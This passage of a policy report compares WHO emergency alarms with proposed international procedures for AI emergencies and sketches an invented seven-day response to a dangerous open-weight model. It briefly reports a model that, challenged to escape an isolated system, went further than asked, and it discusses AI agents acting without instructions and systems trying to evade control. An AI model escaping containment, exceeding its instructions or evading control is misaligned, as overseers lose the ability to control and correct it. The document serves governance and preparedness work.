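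Mythos Preview would probably not have led to escalation, because unusual skill at hacking is neither an incident nor one of the conditions for immediate escalation. Assessors might have raised an alert over an episode described by KQED, in which a researcher challenged an early version to escape from an isolated system and the model went further than asked. But governments needed to know about the model's general ability to find flaws in their software, and none of the eight criteria covers that.

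## What the health cases share, and where AI differs

From 2003 to 2026, health authorities took between a week and almost a year to act on a first report. The table compares eight WHO alarms with the EU's two main decisions on COVID-19 vaccines. "Committee" means WHO's Emergency Committee.

| Case | Who raised the alarm or made the request | Who decided | Days | Legal force | Duty to disclose | Expiry and later review |
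|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | WHO doctor in Hanoi | WHO | 12 | Advice with no basis in the regulations | None for a new disease | No set date; new regulations in 2005 |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Mexico and the United States | Director-General, with the committee | 7 | Advice | 24 hours after assessment | 3 months, renewable; outside review in 2011 |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | Guinea, then Médecins Sans Frontières | Director-General, with the committee | 138 | Advice | 24 hours after assessment | 3 months, renewable; outside panel in 2015 |
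| Ebola, Kivu, 2018–19 | Congo | Director-General, after the committee had refused three times | 350 | Advice | 24 hours after assessment | 3 months, renewable |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A monitoring website, Wuhan's health commission and Taiwan | Director-General, after the committee had split | 30 | Advice | 24 hours after assessment | 3 months, renewable; outside panel in 2021 |
| Mpox, 2022 | Britain | Director-General, against the committee's majority | 77 | Advice | 24 hours after assessment | 3 months, renewable |
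| Mpox, 2023–24 | WHO | Director-General, with the committee | 265 | Advice | 24 hours after assessment | 3 months, renewable |
| Ebola, 2026 | An alert from Ituri to WHO | Director-General alone | 12 | Advice | 24 hours after assessment | 3 months, renewable |
| EU vaccine approval, 2020 | BioNTech and Pfizer | Commission, on its regulator's advice | 76 | Binding | Company must keep supplying trial data | 1 year, renewable |
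| EU vaccine purchases, 2020 | National governments | Commission, with a steering board | 140 | Binding unless a country opts out | Governments see the terms before they are bound | No expiry; auditors' report in 2022 |

The SARS count starts on 28 February 2003, when Carlo Urbani first reported the patient in Hanoi to WHO. The 2026 count starts with WHO's first alert. If it started with Congo's official announcement, as in the Kivu row, it would be two days instead of twelve. The approval count starts on the day the regulator began its review. The purchases count runs from WHO's COVID-19 alarm to the day the steering board began work.

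Only the EU's decisions were binding, and the companies and governments they bound had accepted this beforehand.

### One official or a committee

The 2026 alarm and the three refusals over Kivu suggest that one person with authority decides faster than a committee, but the dates of the six disputed alarms between 2009 and 2024 support this less clearly. Their delays total 867 days, of which 554, or 64 per cent, passed before the committee first met, when the Director-General alone could decide whether to call it. Without Kivu, the share rises to 92 per cent. Some of this waiting was reasonable, since mpox had not yet reached Congo's eastern neighbours for much of the 265 days counted in its case.

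West Africa is the clearest counter-example. Margaret Chan had the same power in 2014 that Tedros used in 2026, but she did not call the committee for 136 days. Once called, it reached a unanimous decision in two days. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, an article on the epidemic in Liberia, argues that the outbreak had met the legal test in March. In 2009, the members met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene them, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. A committee therefore need not delay a decision by more than two days, provided that someone calls it and it can reach a clear answer.

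An official who decides alone may also respond to the wrong signals. WHO declared emergencies over swine flu, Ebola in West Africa and Zika within days of the first infections among US citizens, according to the researcher Hoffman, quoted in York University's account of a study of the three outbreaks. Zika had reached 21 countries by then, and swine flu only three. Three cases are too few to prove a bias, and mpox does not fit the pattern, because Americans had been catching it for about two months before WHO declared an emergency in July 2022.

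Skipping the committee in 2026 also did not bring formal recommendations any sooner. Governments waited five days for them after the alarm. They had waited just as long in 2024, when the committee met on the day of the mpox alarm, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*.

### Whether more levels help

Many of the experts who had to use WHO's all-or-nothing alarm wanted a milder level. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, describe how the idea disappeared from the 2024 amendments. Some governments had proposed a traffic-light system, which the negotiators' draft replaced with an "early action alert". A later version kept only "enhanced action advice", and the final text has neither.

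Zhang and Guo think this was the right result. They argue that WHO already warns governments through a restricted website and public outbreak notices, and that a milder alarm would not bring in more money. They have more faith in the new higher level, because most countries greatly increased their efforts only after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020.

The evidence for both claims is mixed. WHO also had its website and notices in May 2026, but it did not warn the public about the deaths in Ituri until a laboratory had confirmed the cause. By the time WHO used the word "pandemic", hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing, which probably frightened governments more than the word did.

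Swine flu is the main case against graded alarms, because governments had tied vaccine purchases to the top step of a six-step scale. After the backlash, WHO separated its global influenza phases from the measures that national governments take. The 2026 Ebola recommendations used a different kind of grading, with one alarm for everyone and tasks that depended on each country's level of risk. That seems easier to use than a scale with more steps, because a government can see what it has to do without a debate about what to call the event.

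### Rules that people already use

During SARS, WHO had to hold a Saturday morning press conference to alert governments (Katz 2009, *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*). By the H1N1 pandemic six years later, it could reach them through national contact points, and Mexico, Canada and the United States had agreed a joint plan for pandemic influenza. Katz concluded that the system had worked essentially as its designers intended, but she was writing in the first weeks of the pandemic, before the disputes over vaccine contracts and the secret committee.

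Toronto's anger in 2003 supports the other half of this pattern, that states contest improvised measures. But the "pandemic" label in 2020 was also improvised, with no basis in the regulations, and hardly any government objected. The EU's framework for medical supplies has existed since 2022, but no one has used it.

Routine use may do more than prior agreement to make an emergency procedure work. Health ministries use their WHO contact points for ordinary outbreaks all year, so the staff know the procedure when a large one comes. The EU's Health Crisis Board, by contrast, is set up only once an emergency begins.

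### What governments do after an alarm

A fast declaration does not by itself make states follow the advice that comes with it. In May 2026 WHO asked countries to keep their borders open. The next day, an American order took effect barring many foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*. According to Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry a day later, and the Bahamas and Canada followed within ten days of WHO's declaration. The United States extended its ban to permanent residents on 22 May, the day WHO issued its formal recommendations.

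The Dutch airline KLM cancelled flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, partly because these bans meant that other countries might refuse entry to its crews. Congo's health minister called the bans discriminatory, but his government was also negotiating with Washington to end them early, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Uganda followed only some of WHO's advice. It closed its border with Congo, according to AJMC's *Uganda Closes Its High Traffic Border* (2026), but it also traced contacts and postponed a huge festival. It ended its outbreak within four months. The EU's Health Security Committee decided Europe did not need to screen arriving passengers. Governments seem to follow advice when it fits their own view of the risk.

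A country also does not always need a global alarm. In 2022 Uganda stopped an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola, without a PHEIC. The outbreak had 142 confirmed cases, according to *The geography of waiting*, a paper on slow detection in East Africa.

The vaccine contracts of 2009 are the exception, because they took effect automatically.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some researchers already apply these models to AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the course of a type of AI incident into six phases, like those of an infectious disease, and matches each phase to measures such as early monitoring, mandatory reporting or audits. A type of incident can become "endemic", meaning it persists at a steady level, and can get worse again if a safeguard stops working. This approach suits slow, repeated harms such as fraud or psychological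 damage to chatbot users.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites WHO's Emergency Committee as a model for suspending risky experiments, halting the use of AI models and freezing financial flows. But the committee only advises, so the comparison supports letting an AI body issue fast warnings, not giving it the power to shut anything down.

Speed is the most obvious difference. Two data centres linked at 100 gigabits per second can copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. Even an alarm as fast as WHO's over swine flu, which took a week, would come far too late to stop the copying. But a late warning could still give hospitals and banks time to protect themselves.

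AI also differs in who holds the early evidence. WHO's rules depend on governments, which can usually get reports from hospitals and laboratories. Weak reporting can delay detection. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak, 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics with poor connections to the national monitoring system, and officials detected the outbreak about six weeks late. With AI, private companies hold nearly all the early evidence. Under the old health regulations, governments hid outbreaks to avoid sanctions, a problem David Heymann described at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*. A developer that fears a recall has much the same motive to hide an incident. But developers can keep far better records than any clinic, and if they share them, investigators can reconstruct an AI incident in more detail than most outbreaks.

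A laboratory can often identify a virus within days, and doctors treat patients the same way wherever the virus came from. If a hospital's computers fail, the cause could be a faulty update, a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent acting without instructions, and each calls for a different response. A deliberate attacker can also change tactics after reading the official advice.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that AI harms cross categories. For instance, a cyberattack could disable a biological laboratory's safety systems. The paper also cites experiments with climate games, in which players paid much less to avoid a disaster when they did not know where the threshold lay, even if they wanted to cooperate. Governments that disagree about when a model becomes dangerous may behave the same way, although games are only a loose guide to diplomacy.

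Mengesha also worries that health and nuclear authorities learned to coordinate over decades, through repeated crises, and that AI may not allow such gradual learning. It did take SARS for WHO to get its present rules. However, some AI incidents have already provided lessons without doing much harm, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

### Two rival states and dangerous details

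Most countries where WHO has declared an Ebola or mpox emergency had little influence over other governments. An AI emergency would more likely resemble COVID-19, with a great power at its centre. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The paper also argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

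The paper appeared in March 2026, before the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so contact has proved easier than the paper implied. Zhang and colleagues also see Chinese, European and American approaches converging on tests of dangerous abilities, graded responses and fast reporting. These developments make a shared form for reporting incidents more realistic, though they don't give inspectors access to laboratories.

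Openness is also riskier with AI than with disease. The published COVID-19 genome helped laboratories around the world design tests, but rebuilding the virus from it took special skills and equipment. A description of how a model breaks into hospital software could help an attacker within hours, while hospitals might need weeks to fix the software. Health authorities also have to protect some information, but they can usually publish the symptoms, the test and the treatment without helping anyone spread the disease.

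### Where AI is easier

Stopping an outbreak depends on the behaviour of thousands or millions of people, whereas a single company can stop a served model, one that runs only on its developer's computers. When the American government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company switched both off for everyone.

Even after a model's weights have been published, a few hosting sites and cloud providers could act under their own terms of service before governments agree on whether there is an emergency. Software companies can also send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas people in Ituri waited more than three months for a vaccine that might not work.

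But relying on so few companies is itself a risk. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers could disrupt banking, health care and food distribution. An order to switch off a widely used model could do some of the same damage, so officials might hesitate to give it, much as WHO officials hesitated to raise an alarm that could lead to travel bans.

### Three crises compared by Chatham House

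The Chatham House paper also compares three crises, two of them from outside health. It examines when a crisis leads to lasting international rules rather than how fast anyone responded, but its findings are relevant to both.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries used existing powers to lend and to rescue banks. Governments then turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks. Chatham House credits four conditions for this response: the crisis hurt all the major economies, institutions were already in place, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act. It also notes that poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

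In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by registering an internet address. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but few international rules followed, because no international institution had the authority or a procedure ready.

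Chatham House treats the response to COVID-19 as the example to avoid. Governments argued about the virus's origin, many people distrusted the experts, and WHO could not enforce anything. The paper concludes that the pandemic produced "little or no durable international architecture". That is too harsh, since the amended health regulations bind most countries, although WHO's emergency advice under them is still non-binding.

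The financial case supports concentrated authority and prior rules. WannaCry complicates the case for both, because someone with no official position stopped it faster than any institution could have. WannaCry is also the most similar of the three cases to an AI emergency. The attackers used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency a month earlier, and nobody could take it back. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it.

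Three cases chosen for their differences cannot show which condition matters most. The claim that experts understood the financial crisis is doubtful, since banks stopped lending to one another partly because they could not tell who held the losses. The condition of shared harm is more convincing, but AI emergencies may often not meet it. Washington and Beijing would both want to stop a model that attacked hospitals in every country, but if someone used an American model against Chinese hospitals, each government might suspect the other of lying about the cause.

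## A standing procedure for the first seven days

No international body has a procedure for AI emergencies, but several groups have proposed parts of one. Most proposals are meant for national governments or developers and leave open what an international body would do, hour by hour, about a dangerous model that anyone can download. An invented case can show how the parts might fit together and where they would probably fail.

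### What others have proposed

Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had earlier called for binding, globally agreed rules, according to The Elders, a group of former leaders. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

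Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigerators. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, crossing an agreed red line would activate a protocol, such as a duty to report threats. UN offices and other institutions could also write protocols for incidents within their mandates without waiting for a treaty.

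Chatham House would let negotiators put off the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until after governments approve the agreement. The Pandemic Agreement shows the risk of doing this, because governments can't sign it until they settle the details they left for later.

Chatham House would also give national AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, a formal role in crises. Their international network would host rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, notes that developers voluntarily let the institutes test their models, and might stop if the institutes could also punish them. It is therefore safer to leave enforcement to regulators. The experts also supported secure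 channels for reporting incidents across borders, and emergency powers with explicit thresholds, though they did not all agree on every recommendation.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that there is not yet a clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared criteria for detecting such incidents, escalation plans at each developer and regular exercises.

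Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes rules for what AI developers in the United States must report as an incident, and how quickly. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours, through a phone line or mailbox that officials monitor day and night. American nuclear plants already have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

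Ortega's trigger is broader than those in current laws, but it gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests officials could review the documents to prevent this. He leaves open-weight models for later research but mentions that the site hosting a model might have to do the reporting.

### An invented release on a Monday

The following case is hypothetical, and no international body has the powers it describes. Sixty states have set up a coordinating body with a director, a small staff and duty officers who work in shifts. At 09:00 on a Monday, a small company in one of these states publishes the weights of a new model that can break into a widely used hospital records program with very little human help.

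| Step | Power needed | Holder | Fallback | Health precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, Monday 18:00 | Accept reports from anyone | Duty officer and national contact points | Researchers call the body directly | WHO's contact points, on call at all hours |
| Trigger check, Monday 20:00 | Request urgent tests | Duty officer | A university laboratory does the tests | WHO's four questions for judging an outbreak |
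| Provisional alarm, Tuesday 04:00 | Declare an emergency for seven days | Director | The deputy decides | The Ebola alarm of May 2026 |
| Requests, Tuesday 05:00 | Write to companies as well as states | Director | States use their own laws, and hospitals protect themselves | Ebola advice by level of risk |
| Protected sharing, from Tuesday 05:00 | Restrict technical details to named recipients | Duty officer | Only the maker of the hospital program receives them | The EU alert system's separate channel for personal data |
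| Expert review, Thursday 12:00 | Confirm the alarm, narrow it or end it | Panel of outside experts | If they split, the alarm runs until it expires | Emergency Committee meeting two days after the 2026 alarm |
| Written vote, closes the next Monday 09:00 | Extend the alarm by up to 30 days | Member states | Without a quorum, the alarm lapses | The EU's vote after an urgent recognition of an emergency |
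| Expiry, the next Tuesday 04:00 | None, because it is automatic | Nobody | A new alarm needs new evidence | WHO's three-month limit on recommendations |
| Published review, within 90 days | See all records and question staff | Reviewers chosen by the members | National auditors examine the records | The 2011 review of the swine flu response |

### Monday: from the first report to a second test

By 17:00 on Monday, a university team has seen the model break into a copy of the hospital program on a closed test network. The team tells its government's contact point, which calls the duty officer an hour later. If the contact point did not answer, the team could call the body directly, just as WHO can consider reports from doctors and journalists.

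The duty officer does not have to decide how dangerous AI is in general. The members have already agreed on three questions:

- Could someone without specialist training use the model to kill people or shut down an essential service?
- Is the model clearly better at this than models that anyone can already download?
- Would likely victims in more than one country need more than a day to protect themselves?

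The alarm requires a yes to all three questions. If an older public model can do the same damage, removing the new one achieves little, so the body should only warn hospitals about the flaw. The criteria proposed by Gomez and colleagues would remain useful for incidents, but they do not cover a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

A sensitive trigger will cause false alarms, but having a second laboratory confirm each report can prevent most of them. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 models in a year, five are dangerous, and a laboratory wrongly reports 2 per cent of the harmless ones. If the laboratories catch all five, they will make about 20 false reports and five correct ones. If a second laboratory must confirm each report and makes its mistakes independently, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.4 a year (995 × 0.02 × 0.02).

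The duty officer asks a safety institute in another country to test the model without seeing the university's method, because two laboratories that use the same test will often make the same mistake. This takes six hours, including the time to download the weights and find a suitable server.

A model with dangerous biological abilities would be harder to check overnight. Officials can give it written questions and have biologists judge the answers, but testing whether it helps a beginner in a laboratory takes weeks. Members would have to either act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms, or wait while the weights spread.

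### Tuesday: a provisional alarm

The institute confirms the result at 02:00 on Tuesday. The duty officer calls the company and the home state's contact point and gives them two hours to correct any errors, but they cannot veto the alarm. Two hours is much less than the 48 hours WHO's rules allow for agreement with an affected state, but the company and the home state can still argue their case before the experts on Thursday.

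At 04:00, 19 hours after the release, the director raises a provisional alarm. The alarm names the model, describes the danger in general terms and lasts seven days. The director decides alone because in the disputed WHO alarms, most of the delay came before anyone called the committee. Officials with clear authority can be even faster. Ortega notes that the American aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first crash into the World Trade Center in 2001. But after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the governor of Pennsylvania took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation.

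A director could abuse this power, for example to please a government that pays a large share of the budget. Developers that keep their weights private would also benefit if a free competitor disappeared. To limit abuse, the alarm could cover only the named model and its altered copies, and the director would have to publish the reasons the same day. A laboratory that receives money from a competitor would not be allowed to confirm a report. Members could also compensate a company if the experts find that the alarm was wrong, which would give members a reason to appoint a careful director.

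The director might also do nothing, as Margaret Chan did for months in 2014. Chatham House wants national emergency powers to start automatically when certain conditions hold. An international body could use a milder version, in which the alarm starts six hours after the second test unless the director publishes reasons against it.

### Requests to companies and states

At 05:00 the body sends out its requests.

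| Recipient | Request | Reply due |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the hospital program | Repair the flaw and say when the fix will be ready | 4 hours |
| Sites that host the weights | Stop downloads and look for altered copies | 6 hours |
| Cloud providers | Remove the model from their catalogues and refuse new customers who ask to run it | 24 hours |
| States whose hospitals use the program | Warn hospitals and help them disconnect the most exposed systems | 24 hours |
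| All other states | Watch for attacks and report them | 48 hours |

If people download the model 200 times an hour, 4,000 copies exist by 05:00, and no request can recall them. Stopping downloads prevents up to 4,800 more each day. Hosts can find exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, so this search misses the compressed versions that users often publish within hours of a popular model's release. Cloud providers also have trouble finding copies, because they usually cannot see what a customer runs on a rented server. The takedown mainly gives the maker of the hospital program time to repair it, so that maker has the shortest deadline.

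None of these requests is binding. Chatham House thinks globally agreed, binding rules to keep autonomous AI systems from making a crisis worse are decades away at best. A company or state that refuses a request could at least be required to explain why in writing by the request's deadline. WHO does not require this of governments that ignore its advice. The body should publish the replies only after the alarm ends, because a list of hosts that refused would show attackers where to find the model.

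States could also use their own powers, but even an urgent order from the European Commission would probably take several days and would not cover the hosts. So for the first few days, the procedure depends on hosts and cloud providers acting under their own terms of service.

### The antitrust problem

Many of these companies are American, and American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several cloud providers jointly refused to run a rival's model, the model's developer could call this a boycott.

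A lawsuit from September 2026 shows that the risk is real. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development together for safety, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. No court appears to have ruled on it yet.

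The suit concerns the pace of a whole industry, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would treat removing one file for a week. But a cloud provider's lawyer who remembers it might still advise the provider on Tuesday morning to wait.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The body would therefore write to each company separately, and each would decide alone. It would tell them how to recognise the model and what the danger is, but would hold no joint calls about prices, customers or release dates. Staff would record every contact in case a court later asked whether the companies had made a deal.

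Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for one. Earlier in the year, senators had sought a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics outside government, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

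Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. But many of the experts welcomed official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a company's plan.

In March 2020, American antitrust agencies set a precedent for fast guidance by promising to answer questions about COVID-19 projects within seven days. Seven days would still be too slow on Tuesday morning, so hosts and cloud providers would need letters from the agencies before any emergency. Those letters also would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September. Only Congress could rule those out, and it could limit the protection to companies that follow a public body's written request for a few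 days. Such a law would be far narrower than permission to slow down a whole industry.

### Who sees the details

The university's report describes how the model got into the hospital program. The program's maker needs that description to repair the flaw, but a criminal could use it too. If all sixty states receive it, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within the week, the chance of at least one leak is 45 per cent (1 − 0.99^60), compared with 6 per cent if only six receive it.

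The body therefore sends the details only to the maker of the program and five safety institutes, which have signed confidentiality terms in advance. Everyone else learns which program is at risk and how to protect it. If the details leak, the body must tell every hospital immediately, because keeping them secret would help only the attackers.

Governments outside this small group have to trust its findings. If all the institutes came from allied rich countries, as Chatham House suggests for the first response teams, many governments would suspect a political motive. Including institutes from other regions would reduce this suspicion but somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

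The weights need no protection in this case because they are already public. With stolen or unreleased weights, each extra copy would add to the danger, so the institutes should test the model where it is and share only the results.

### Thursday: the experts

On Tuesday, the body sends the evidence to nine people from its list of experts already checked for conflicts of interest. They include a hospital technology manager and a lawyer as well as AI and security specialists, because the requests affect patients and companies. Each writes a short opinion before the meeting, as Heath proposed for WHO, so that the first speaker does not sway the rest. The body publishes their names at the start to avoid the suspicion that secrecy caused during swine flu.

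By Thursday noon the maker has released a fix, and about half the hospitals have installed it. The experts agree that the danger was real. They advise keeping the block on downloads but withdraw the advice to disconnect hospital systems, because delayed treatment is now the greater risk.

If the experts had split, the alarm would have continued until its expiry date, but the director could not have added requests. If they had found that the evidence was wrong, the director would have had to end the alarm within an hour and tell every recipient.

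### The vote and the expiry date

On Friday at 09:00 the staff send all sixty states the experts' report and a draft 30-day extension. The vote closes on Monday at 09:00, exactly a week after the release. A ministry that works only on weekdays has only Friday to decide, so each contact point must be able to reach someone over the weekend who has authority to vote.

Suppose 34 states reply, with 21 in favour of the extension and 13 against. If the extension needs a majority of all members, it fails, because that requires 31 votes. If it needs a majority of the votes cast and a quorum of 20, it passes. The second rule suits non-binding requests better, because an alarm should not end just because overworked ministries did not reply, and an outvoted state can still ignore the requests. If members ever made the measures binding, they would have good reason to require a larger majority.

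Without the vote, the alarm would lapse at 04:00 on Tuesday and hosts could offer the model again. The copies would be no safer, but by then most hospitals should have repaired the flaw. Each further extension would need another vote before the current extension expires, to avoid a gap like the one in WHO's Ebola recommendations in August 2026.

The members, rather than the director, choose the reviewers. The review should include the time of each decision, the cost to the company, and which hosts and states acted on the requests. The reviewers can keep the technical details in a confidential annex.

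### If the developer runs the model itself

If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. The developer also holds most of the evidence. An outside laboratory can send the model questions but cannot see who else has misused it. A duty to report within 24 hours, like the one Ortega proposes, therefore matters more for such a model than for one with open weights.

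Shutting the model down may also do more harm, because hospitals and banks may depend on it. The body should therefore ask for the mildest measure that works. The developer could first block the dangerous use and suspicious accounts, then limit the model to approved users, and shut it down only if these steps fail.

The response also depends on whether the system resists control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. These stop the activity automatically and allow a quick restart, like trading halts on a stock exchange. If a system tries to evade control, the paper proposes increasingly strong measures that could end with shutting down networks or even power supplies. An advisory body could recommend such measures, but only governments could carry them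 out, and a mistake could kill people.

Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting the measures before removing the threat recreates the original danger. Members voting on an extension should therefore know whether outside testers have confirmed the repair.

### If the home state refuses

Suppose the home state rejects the finding early on Tuesday and tells its company to keep the model online. If the model's weights are open, the body can continue, because anyone can test the file and most of the hosts are in other countries. The body publishes the government's objection next to the alarm and lets the government's representatives address the experts on Thursday, but they cannot postpone the meeting. The company may still offer the weights on its website. Other governments could ask internet providers to block the site, which would slow downloads but not stop them.

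A refusal is much more serious if the developer runs the model itself. The institutes may lose access to the model, and nobody outside the country can switch it off. Chatham House recommends emergency back-channels between governments, based on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. The planned American-Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry such a request, but neither government would have to agree to it.

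If talks fail, the body can still warn hospitals, and other states can block the service on their own territory. But an attacker in a country that does not block it could keep using the model. No voting rule would solve this, because a government that has not accepted binding orders can ignore the vote.

### What drills would have to test

Aviation and nuclear operators must rehearse emergencies regularly, but many organisations have never tested their plans for AI incidents, according to The Future Society. The times in the invented case are guesses, and only drills can show which of them are realistic. The body would need to measure at least these:

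- how many contact points answer an unannounced call at 03:00 on a Sunday, and how many can reach someone with authority within an hour
- whether two institutes with different tests reach the same result within six hours
- how many altered copies of a harmless test model the hosts can find
- how many states return their votes over a weekend.

Some drills should use a harmless model without telling the participants. Otherwise staff will learn to expect every exercise to end in an alarm. Another drill could start with a convincing report that turns out to be wrong on Wednesday, to measure how long hospitals take to hear that the danger is over. The organisers should also make the director unreachable, leak a fake technical report and have the home state withdraw halfway through.

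Companies need to bring their antitrust lawyers to the exercises, since a host that cooperates in a drill may hesitate when a real developer threatens to sue. The body should publish each country's results, so that a government whose contact point never answers has a reason to fix the problem. If only fifteen states voted in a drill, a real alarm would have lapsed for lack of a quorum, and the members would have to change the quorum rule or their weekend staffing.
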